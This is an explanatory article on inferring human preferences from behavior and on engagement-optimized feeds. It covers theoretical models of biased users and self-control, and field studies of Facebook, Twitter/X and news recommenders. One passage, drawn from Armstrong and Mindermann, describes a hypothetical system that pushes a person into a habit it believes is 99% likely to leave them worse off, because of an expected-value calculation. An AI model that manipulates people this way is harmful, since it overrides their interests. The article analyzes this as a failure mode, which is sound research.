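The tasks were small grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The simulated people included a rational planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and people who were too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the maximum reward a system could earn by planning with the inferred rewards. Averaging their results over the types of people gives:

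| Method | People without noise | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes people are rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes people are Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learns biases, assumes near-rationality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Exact planner, assumes no biases | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning people's biases gave better results on average than assuming a fixed model. But the network only approximates planning, which worsened its results. With rational people, an exact planner achieved 98% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the networks that learned biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their figures support this for people without noise, but not for noisy people, with whom the exact planner did far worse than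 both of these networks.

They also dropped the assumption of near-rationality and trained the same network from scratch, learning the planner and rewards together. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, this network predicted 69% of moves correctly on average, compared with 61% for the network that started out near-rational. However, a system using its inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum, compared with 86% for a system using the rewards inferred by the near-rational network.

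The network that predicted new behavior better led to much worse decisions, so an engineer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the useless one. The networks differed only in their starting point, which is how Shah and colleagues built in the assumption about the link.

One limitation is that the people were simulated. The 3% figure is also suspicious because it is identical to one decimal place for all twelve types. However, a variant that trained the planner and the rewards in turn also failed. It predicted 61% of moves, as many as the near-rational network, but its inferred rewards earned −4% of the maximum.

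### From failing to help to doing harm

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even perfect prediction does not help a learner choose among the rational, anti-rational and indifferent planners. It does not show that better prediction does harm, since a learner with a less accurate human model faces the same choice and has no better way of making it.

Better prediction does harm only if something else also happens. The more accurate model might lead the system to a worse explanation of the person's behavior, as it did in the test by Shah and colleagues. Or the system might already have a wrong explanation, and better predictions might help it act on that explanation more effectively.

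An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how the second kind of harm could arise when a system can influence people. In its everyday example, people buy a product because of a manipulative advertisement, and the system infers that they really like the product.

Suppose that a person left alone achieves 10 by their real values. The system could instead push them into a habit that is worth 9 by those values. It gives a 1% probability to another explanation, in which the person truly wants whatever they have been pushed into, and the habit is worth 200. The expected value of pushing them is then

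0.01 · 200 + 0.99 · 9 = 10.91

This is more than 10, so the system pushes them, even though it assigns a 99% probability to this making them worse off. A more accurate human model would increase the danger if it helped the system find habits that people take up easily.

### What behavior reveals about an agent

Behavior can leave important questions open even when the observer knows what an agent wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an observer who sees an AI system's decisions and their results, and knows what the system is trying to maximize. The system is competent, meaning it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

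In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. The observer wants to know which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen. In one, A works for 20% of these patients and B for 80%. In the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell from the AI's past behavior which model it uses, so they can't predict its choice.

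Without any data, the AI could believe that B's success rate is anywhere from 100 percentage points lower than A's to 100 points higher. The observations narrow that range to between 40 points lower and 80 points higher, and observing the AI in more environments can narrow it further. But if the environment changes in a completely unspecified way, past behavior rules out nothing. Bellot and colleagues also prove that we can use an AI's behavior to bound how much harm it believes its decisions cause, but can't use it to tell whether the AI believes those decisions are fair.

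A preference learner is in a harder position because it doesn't know the person's objective. If an AI secretly pursues an objective different from the known one, and the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the AI's behavior in the old environment does not limit what it might choose in a new one.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for biased users. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose that two options succeed 20% and 60% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes. The options then seem to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. The user's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really do succeed that often, so a system with access only to the choices cannot tell the two users apart.

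The system can sometimes tell a bias from a preference by intervening. For example, people with confirmation bias discount evidence against what they already believe. If the system makes a favored option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a confident user with strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on the user's beliefs, and it requires the system to sabotage the user's choices.

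### Ways around the problem

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few weak ones, combined with enough data, will suffice to infer what a person values.

The Boltzmann model with a positive β already makes an assumption of this kind. It assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them, so it excludes the anti-rational planner but also treats common mistakes as preferences. Other assumptions may exclude too little. For example, requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the empty explanations but allow a mixture of them, in which the planner is indifferent in some situations and the reward favors whatever the person does in the others.

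The system could also ask people directly. At noon, the late-night viewer could say that they want to be asleep by 1 a.m. In Christiano's version of the problem, this adds no data, because the table already includes the person's answer to every question. Relying on the noon answer instead adds an assumption that it reflects their values better than their choice at 1 a.m. That assumption is often reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

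*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists three ways to distinguish worlds that passive records can't tell apart: reliable statements of preference, interventions, and justified limits on which worlds are possible. A learner can also combine several kinds of feedback to depend less on any single assumption. If someone's choices, plans and later regrets all indicate the same preference, the learner is wrong only if all three are misleading in the same way.

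A system may be able to help people without knowing exactly what they value. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Recommendations based on these preferences improved route quality by 16–24%. This is the kind of narrow task where Christiano expects simple models of error to work, because most drivers choose reasonable routes.

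A reader of Christiano's post suggests that when preferences are less clear, the system should protect the person's ability to choose for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well. For the late-night viewer, that could mean pausing after each video and asking whether to continue. A pause does little harm if the viewer is enjoying the videos, and gives them a chance to stop if they are not.

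## A feed built for people with self-control problems

Accurate predictions can do harm even when a system's designer only wants to help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a smart pantry, which restocks a kitchen by tracking what its owner eats. Its maker sells it like any other appliance, so the company profits only if owners like the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it.

At first the pantry works well. The milk never runs out, and the pantry orders samples of new foods that the owner turns out to enjoy. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and used to manage this by buying only a few small bags. Because the owner finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

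Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, because the pantry records what the owner eats but not what they want. A longer record would improve the pantry's forecasts of what the owner will eat, but it would not show whether to order more Doritos, because the owner finishes the bag whether or not they are glad to have it.

### Two selves and one feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this idea into a model of a social media feed. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

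Each user has two selves. The impulsive self (system 1) reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self (system 2) decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account the time that the impulsive self is likely to waste. The model has four quantities:

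- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness, after the British word for food that makes people want another bite.

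A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This phase ends after each item with probability 1 − q, so it lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v̄ − W more than the alternative. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The probability of watching at least one unwanted item is p, of watching at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to an average of p/(1 − p) items. Each of these gives the user nothing and costs W. Therefore

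expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility would be negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that W = 1, v̄ = 1.2 and q = 0.9, and that the platform can change only how moreish the feed is:

| Moreishness (p) | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 |
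| 2/3 | 0 | 12 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 0 (the user quits) |

Two hypothetical platforms both treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users. The first has a crude predictor that forecasts session length correctly up to p = 0.5 but wrongly predicts that it levels off after that. It has no reason to go beyond p = 0.5, and its users get a utility of 1. The second forecasts session length exactly for every feed, including the point at which users quit. It chooses p = 2/3, and its users get a utility of zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with a utility of zero for any values of v̄, q and W that make the feed worth visiting at p = 0.

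This example passes all three checks for whether better prediction did harm. The second platform predicts behavior better, and its users are worse off. The link also causes the harm. If the second platform kept its predictor but penalized any time beyond the ten items users want, it would choose p = 0, and utility would rise to 2.

Utility cannot fall below zero in the model because users know in advance whether a visit would leave them worse off. Someone who had not noticed the feed becoming more moreish could fall below zero. At p = 0.75, they would on average watch 13 items and end up with a utility of −1. The model also leaves out habits, since past viewing does not change how much the user enjoys or craves the next item. Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit the model to any real platform, so it shows how this kind of harm could arise but not how common it is.

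### When longer sessions are good news

Better prediction helps if the available feeds differ in quality rather than moreishness. In another example, Kleinberg and colleagues keep p at zero and raise v̄ and q by equal amounts. With the numbers above, raising both by about 0.009 lengthens sessions from 10 items to 11 and increases utility from 2 to 2.3. Raising them by about 0.017 gives 12 items and a utility of 2.6. The feed with the longest sessions is therefore also the best one for users.

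p and v̄ will often change together, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each increase of 0.1 in p adds 0.04 to v̄. Utility then rises from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 11 items. The longest sessions, about 15 items, come at p = 0.84, where utility is zero. A platform that gradually improved its predictor would help its users at first and later harm them.

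Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best feed, there are only two possible reasons. One is that it is more moreish. The other is that it holds the reflective self's interest for longer but offers less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. For example, a tutorial with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 takes two items on average and is worth 4, while a padded version with v̄ = 1.2 and q = 0.9 takes ten and is worth 2. The user has no self-control problem here, because p is zero for both versions, but a platform that maximized session length would still choose the padded one.

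If no feed is very moreish and all feeds offer about the same value per item, maximizing session length is nearly the best policy. Suppose p is never above 0.05, v̄ is always within 0.01 of 1.2, and sessions on the best feed last ten items. The user then loses at most about 0.26 by getting the feed with the longest sessions instead of the best one. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content that isn't very moreish to salad, and more moreish content to junk food.

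### What session data leave out

A platform cannot tell from session lengths which kind of content it has. If the average session grows from 10 items to 11, utility may have fallen to 1 or risen to 2.3.

Looking at the whole distribution of session lengths does not solve the problem, because swapping p and q leaves that distribution unchanged. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, users want ten items on average and watch one more. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.9, they want two and watch nine more. Every session length is exactly as probable in the second case as in the first. (The second feed would need a v̄ of at least 5.5 for anyone to visit it.)

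Other data can help, and the simplest way to get it is to ask users how long they wanted to stay. If they wanted ten items and watched eleven, then p/(1 − p) = 1, so p = 0.5. But the platform should not just minimize this unwanted time, because it would be zero if nobody visited, and in the example where moreish content is also more enjoyable, the best feed leads to some unwanted time.

A platform can also ask users after each session how satisfied they are. If q is greater than p, satisfaction eventually rises with session length, and if p is greater than q, it eventually falls. This distinguishes the two feeds that session lengths could not, but it doesn't show whether making the feed more moreish helped users. On the feed with p = 2/3, which is worth nothing to users on average, satisfaction still rises with length in sessions of more than about eight items, because very long sessions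 are mostly ones in which the reflective self stayed interested. To find out whether a change helped, the platform has to compare average satisfaction with and without the change, including among people who stopped visiting.

The number of visitors is informative too, because people differ in what else they could be doing. In the running example, someone whose alternative is worth 1.1 per item would visit when p = 0 but not when p = 0.5. So if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the feed has probably become more moreish. Higher quality would also lengthen sessions, but it would attract more people.

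Design changes can also test whether content is moreish. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over. Users who are still interested will carry on, and those who were only hooked will leave, so many departures right after breaks are a sign of moreish content. Autoplay removes that chance, so if it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform had the same aim as a break, but they were celebrity clips, which may have hooked some viewers.

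Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that behaviors differ in how automatic they are. People often click without thinking, but reading an article to the end or writing a comment takes more deliberation. Content that gets many clicks but little deliberate engagement is therefore suspect. They also suggest surveying a small sample and applying the results to similar people. A survey might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while teenage athletes mostly don't mind. Search engines already make a simple correction by discounting clicks on results near the top of the page, which people tend to click even when better ones are lower down.

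All of these methods need a theory of behavior. For example, a platform can learn from users leaving after a break only if it assumes that breaks interrupt impulsive viewing. The extra data let the platform use a better link, but someone still has to supply that link.

Users can also try to correct the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive self decides for how long. Suppose tempting content holds the user for ten minutes and more rewarding content for five. An algorithm that maximizes engagement gains by switching to the rewarding content only if the user refuses the tempting content more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up any enjoyment the tempting content offers. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users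 who look far enough ahead, and that the algorithm steers everyone else toward its own objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that brings the user no benefit in itself, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to look.

### Recommending what people will actually watch

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, temptation affects how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study how it affects what people choose. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

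choice score = λ · enrichment + (1 − λ) · temptation

The options include something outside the platform, such as studying or gambling. Suppose that λ = 0.25, so that temptation counts three times as much as enrichment. A lecture has an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 0, a popular science show has 5 and 7, and a cat video has 1 and 9. Gambling has 0 and 8, and studying for an exam has 9 and 2. The table shows what the user does and how much enrichment they get:

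| Recommendation | If the alternative is gambling | If the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Gambles (0) | Studies (9) |
| Science show | Watches the show (5) | Watches the show (5) |
| Cat video | Watches the cat video (1) | Watches the cat video (1) |
| Science show and cat video | Watches the cat video (1) | Watches the cat video (1) |

A recommender that perfectly predicts clicks will choose the cat video in both situations. Recommending the most enriching item doesn't always work either, because the gambler will ignore the lecture. The gambler does best with the science show, and the student with a recommendation they will ignore. The last row shows that an extra option can do harm, though adding the cat video would make no difference to a user who always picks the most enriching option.

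Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to make, in each round, the recommendation that leads to the most enrichment for the user on average, counting the times they choose something else. This policy requires accurate predictions of choices as well as a measure of enrichment, so better prediction is useful to a system that doesn't treat choices as a direct measure of value.

To estimate enrichment, they combine choices with ratings, on the assumption that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. For example, if enrichment has a weight of 75% in ratings and 25% in choices, then

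enrichment = (3 · rating score − choice score) / 2

The cat video has a rating score of 3 and a choice score of 7, so the formula correctly gives it an enrichment of 1. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that people are less impulsive when they rate than when they choose. If they are just as impulsive when they rate, the cat video's rating score is also 7, and the formula gives it an enrichment of 7. The same error lowers the estimate for the lecture to 1.75, so the system would rank the cat video far above the lecture.

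In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method provided more enrichment than ranking items by predicted clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It did so even when it estimated people's tastes from past ratings and choices, although it was still given the average enrichment of the alternatives outside the platform. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a real platform could estimate this average with brief surveys. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the outside alternatives were more tempting and less enriching, because it kept people away from them.

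Anwar and colleagues also ran a test based on MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were recommended but passed over, so they simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and treated their own model's estimated values as the truth. The test shows that the method works if the model is right, but is not evidence that the model describes real viewers.

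### When users choose what they like

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a model in which engagement is a poor guide to what users value, even though they have no self-control problem. In each round, the platform recommends two items, and the user picks the one they prefer or does something else. Everyone likes popular content moderately. Niche content is worth a great deal to a few people and has negative value for the rest. For example, it could be worth 99 to one user in a hundred and −1 to everyone else, for an average of zero.

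If popular content is worth 1, a user who sees two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, the rate falls to 76% for users who don't like niche content. For fans it rises to almost 100%, but it can't go higher however much they love the niche item, because the engagement measure counts every choice equally. If fans are rare enough, a platform that maximizes engagement will never show niche content or find out who the fans are.

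Besbes and colleagues propose showing each user one popular and one niche item at first, then dropping the niche content if the user's choices suggest they aren't a fan of it. They calculate that when fans are very rare and popular content is worth 1, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4% if the platform values each round 1% less than the one before. If the platform cares only about the current round, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29.3%. They also simulated a simpler policy for platforms that don't know how common fans are. It shows everyone a mix for a fixed number of rounds, then shows each user only the type they chose more often. When niche content appealed to few enough people, this also raised utility substantially, and platforms that valued the future highly lost little engagement.

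The average gain is large because a few people gain a lot. In the example with one fan in a hundred, the fan gains about 97 per round, while everyone else loses a little during the first round or two. The model also assumes that fans value niche content more when they are rarer, so the average gain stays high however few fans there are.

Better prediction would help in this model, because a platform that already knew each user's tastes would show niche content to fans, which would raise both engagement and utility. But maximizing engagement gives the platform too little reason to collect the data it needs. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, the platform can know exactly how users will behave and still choose the worst feed for them.

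### Which self should the feed serve?

The two-selves model evaluates a feed by the reflective self's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat these as the person's "actual" preferences, as Peysakhovich did for the dieter. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose with more deliberation, but concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes a similar approach in economics. Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. The paper argues that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is no good reason to believe such an agent exists.

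One example is an experiment in which workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of day when someone chooses is not a good reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices seem inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing the Mars bar or the apple.

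Better reasoning might not settle the question either. Infante and colleagues imagine someone with perfect intelligence, memory and self-control who is otherwise like an ordinary cafeteria customer. Ordinary customers are more likely to take cream cake when it is displayed prominently, and the perfect reasoner might be too, since logic doesn't determine how much anyone should want cake. Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

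Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* gives an example closer to the late-night viewer. Norah chooses an apple a week in advance, but on the day she chooses a Snickers bar. A feed that follows her earlier choice would give her the apple. But people want both health and pleasure, and there may be no single correct way to balance them. A post on the London School of Economics blog concludes that inconsistent choices may all be acceptable, unless there is a specific reason, such as a false belief, to think one of them was a mistake.

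Correcting preferences also has defenders. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that correction can make sense without an inner rational agent if we base it on structural rather than procedural rationality. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025) argue that theorists should state which values they rely on when they decide what is good for someone.

To see how much depends on this judgment in the running example, suppose that each item the user watches after the reflective self has had enough is worth x, instead of nothing, because the impulsive self's enjoyment counts too. Utility is then 1 + x on the feed with p = 0.5 and 2x on the feed with p = 2/3. At x = 0.5, these come to 1.5 and 1, so the more accurate predictor still leaves the user worse off, even though the impulsive self's enjoyment counts for something. It makes them better off only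 if x is greater than 1, which means that the unplanned viewing is worth more than whatever else they could have done with the time.

Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic. They describe the decision as one about which of a user's selves to serve, and suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement. They expect users to pick their system every time, because it serves the self making that choice. But the answer then depends on when the platform asks, and the same person might answer differently at 1 a.m., halfway through a video.

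## Field studies of feeds and recommendations

Several teams have tested whether real feeds fail in the way these models suggest. Most compared a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement with one that makes no predictions. Others compared systems that learn from different kinds of behavior, which tests the link between behavior and preferences rather than the predictor. Only one large experiment, at Netflix, gave some people a better recommender than it gave others.

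### Two algorithms on Facebook

Facebook's News Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts, and its People You May Know algorithm suggests new friends. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) compared the two because people scroll through posts with little thought but choose friends more carefully. In a survey of 300 users, people reported more deliberation over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures.

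Psychologists have found that prejudice affects quick decisions more than slow ones. An algorithm that learns from quick reactions should therefore favor the user's own group more than the user would on reflection. In the model by Agan and colleagues, people click as if an out-group member's post were worth (1 − b) times its true value, and b is larger for quick decisions. Ranking by predicted clicks would then place these posts too low, even if the predictions were perfect.

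To test this, interviewers viewed US users' Facebook accounts through screen sharing on video calls. They recorded the first 60 items in News Feed for 662 people and the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of them, and noted the apparent race of each friend or suggested friend. Users rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. Users' ratings showed no clear preference for their own race. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias, and the data rule out an own-race advantage of more than 0.19 places.

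A repeat with 200 users in India, which compared Hindus and Muslims, gave a similar result. News Feed ranked posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher. In friend suggestions, the estimated advantage was about a fifth of a place, though the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.84 places.

Interviewers also recorded the last ten posts that 104 of the US users had reacted to or commented on. Posts from the users' own group made up 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feed, and 59.9% of those they had reacted to or commented on. Their reactions were thus more biased toward their own group than their stated wishes were, and the feed was in between.

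The audit's results fit the theory, but Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways. The ratings also differed, because users rated how familiar each suggested friend was, not how much they wanted to add them. The audit did not measure how accurately either algorithm predicts behavior, so it can't show that the link alone caused the difference.

### Hurried and unhurried choices

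Agan and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments in which they built the algorithm themselves. Participants chose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and a gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock.

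In the first experiment, with 981 people, unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained the same kind of algorithm on each set of choices, with the same ten inputs, and had both versions rank films for the same new users. The version trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher, and the other version ranked them about one place higher.

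The second experiment, with 753 white men, is less convincing. The algorithm that learned from hurried choices was again more biased (3.3 places compared with 1.9). But the hurried participants favored their own group slightly less than the unhurried ones (0.5 points compared with 0.8), and neither figure was clearly different from zero. A chance difference in the training data affects every prediction an algorithm makes, so the gap between the two rankings may partly reflect noise.

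These experiments also show how an algorithm can exaggerate a small bias. Suppose posts from a user's own group have click rates 1 percentage point higher on average. Features available to the algorithm, such as topic, make click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and other features add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we pick one post from each group at random, the own-group post has the higher click rate 56% of the time. But it has the higher *predicted* click rate 76% of the time, because the predictions leave out most of the variation that obscures the difference between groups.

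A better predictor would help here. If the algorithm had data on everything that affects clicks, the 76% would fall to 56%. The feed would still copy the bias in people's clicks but would no longer exaggerate it.

Agan and colleagues suggest correcting the rest by comparing automatic behaviors with more deliberate ones, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan do. This assumes the more deliberate behavior is closer to what people want.

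### Changing only what the system predicts

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested the link more cleanly in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to read it. They then trained two sets of models on the same people and inputs, one to predict actual wants and the other to predict ideal wants. The two sets were about equally accurate, with average errors of 25.2 and 24.4 points on a 100-point scale.

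In the main experiment, 6,488 new people received an article that matched their predicted actual wants, one that matched their predicted ideal wants, or one chosen at random. The first two methods often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they would have differed. Except for clicks and willingness to pay, the answers are on a seven-point scale:

| | Actual wants | Ideal wants |
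|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The predictors were equally good, so the change of target probably caused these differences. A system optimized for clicks would choose the first column, and its users would feel less well off than they could have.

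The experiment has some limits. The researchers chose the ten articles they could recommend partly because what people actually wanted to read differed from what they ideally wanted to read, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary content. Each person received only one recommendation. People who say they would ideally read an article may also be inclined to say that it made them better off, even if it didn't. And those who got what they actually wanted enjoyed it more, so which kind of recommendation is better depends partly on which of a person's selves we ask, as it did in the two-selves model.

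Recommendations based on actual wants beat the random articles on every measure, including whether people felt better off and how much they would pay. So predicting even the worse target was better for people than choosing articles at random.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes a similar comparison on a real platform. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

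The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations). After reading them, users felt worse about their own political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations). Twitter had already found in internal experiments that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

However, when the researchers asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the algorithm's tweets scored slightly higher overall than tweets chosen simply by recency, by 0.06 standard deviations. They scored lower only among political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations.

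A chronological feed has neither the predictor nor the link, so this comparison changes both at once. It can't show whether a more accurate version of the algorithm would have chosen better or worse political tweets. It also covers a single moment, and 56% of the participants were Democrats, a higher share than among Twitter users in general.

### Ranking by stated preferences

The researchers also tested what would happen if the feed followed users' own ratings. They kept the ten tweets each user most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that user had rated. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection, and they made readers happier.

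The drawback was less exposure to the other side, since nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by users' political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Users' stated preferences were therefore biased toward their own political group, unlike the ratings in the Facebook audit, which showed no clear bias toward users' own race. The Twitter study suggests that people may favor their political side deliberately and not just by reflex.

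This drawback may be avoidable. Many tweets had equal ratings, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they broke them in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the user's own side. The pool of tweets was also small, and the engagement-based algorithm had picked about half of it. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that users would have been glad to see.

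Asking people about every post is impractical, so in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked about their general values. A language model labeled the values expressed in each post, and the system ranked the posts in each person's X (formerly Twitter) feed by how well they matched that person's values. The new and original rankings were almost uncorrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could tell the two rankings apart, though this became harder when they adjusted several values at once. Users' ability to recognize a feed that matches their values doesn't show that they are better off with it.

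For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed twenty young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. When these participants designed a feed for an imaginary user, they made it higher in quality than an engagement-based feed and found it more satisfying. They still included some entertaining posts, so they did not treat engagement as worthless. The researchers excluded people without this gap between stated preferences and behavior, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

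### Does smarter prediction drift further from users' values?

A 2026 study of X does not provide the missing evidence about accuracy. The paper does not support the summary in Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, which says that the smarter the algorithm gets at reading people's behavior, "the further it drifts from what you actually care about."

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 US users of X in the fall of 2024 for *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They measured how much each user cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model labeled the values in posts from the accounts the users followed. The researchers then worked out which values made the algorithm more likely to promote a post. They also recorded what the users did on X over the following 24 hours.

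The table shows how closely the ranking of values in each case matched users' own ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no relation.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

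People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts from those accounts that did not match those values. A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues compared values under a single algorithm and did not vary how well it predicted behavior, so we can't tell from their data whether a worse predictor would have matched people's values better or worse. In the table, likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well. Only replies did not, and they made up just 6.8% of engagement. The results for likes and reposts contradict Stanford University's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

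The paper's own explanation concerns the link between predicted behavior and a post's score. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. For an infuriating political post, both chances are 1%. With equal weights, the photo scores 0.101 and the political post 0.02. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.127 and the political post 0.28. The change in weight puts the political post first, even though the predictions are the same.

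If the user then argues under the political post, the algorithm may learn to show more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this feedback loop affects Democrats more because they see more content they disagree with on X, but say this still needs a causal test. The evidence on replies is limited, since the study has only 961 labeled acts of engagement, from 149 people.

The result for replies also complicates the correction that Agan and colleagues propose. Writing a reply takes more thought than tapping a like button, yet replies matched people's values less well. People can think hard about a post because they object to it. A platform that gave more weight to deliberate behavior could therefore match users' values less well.

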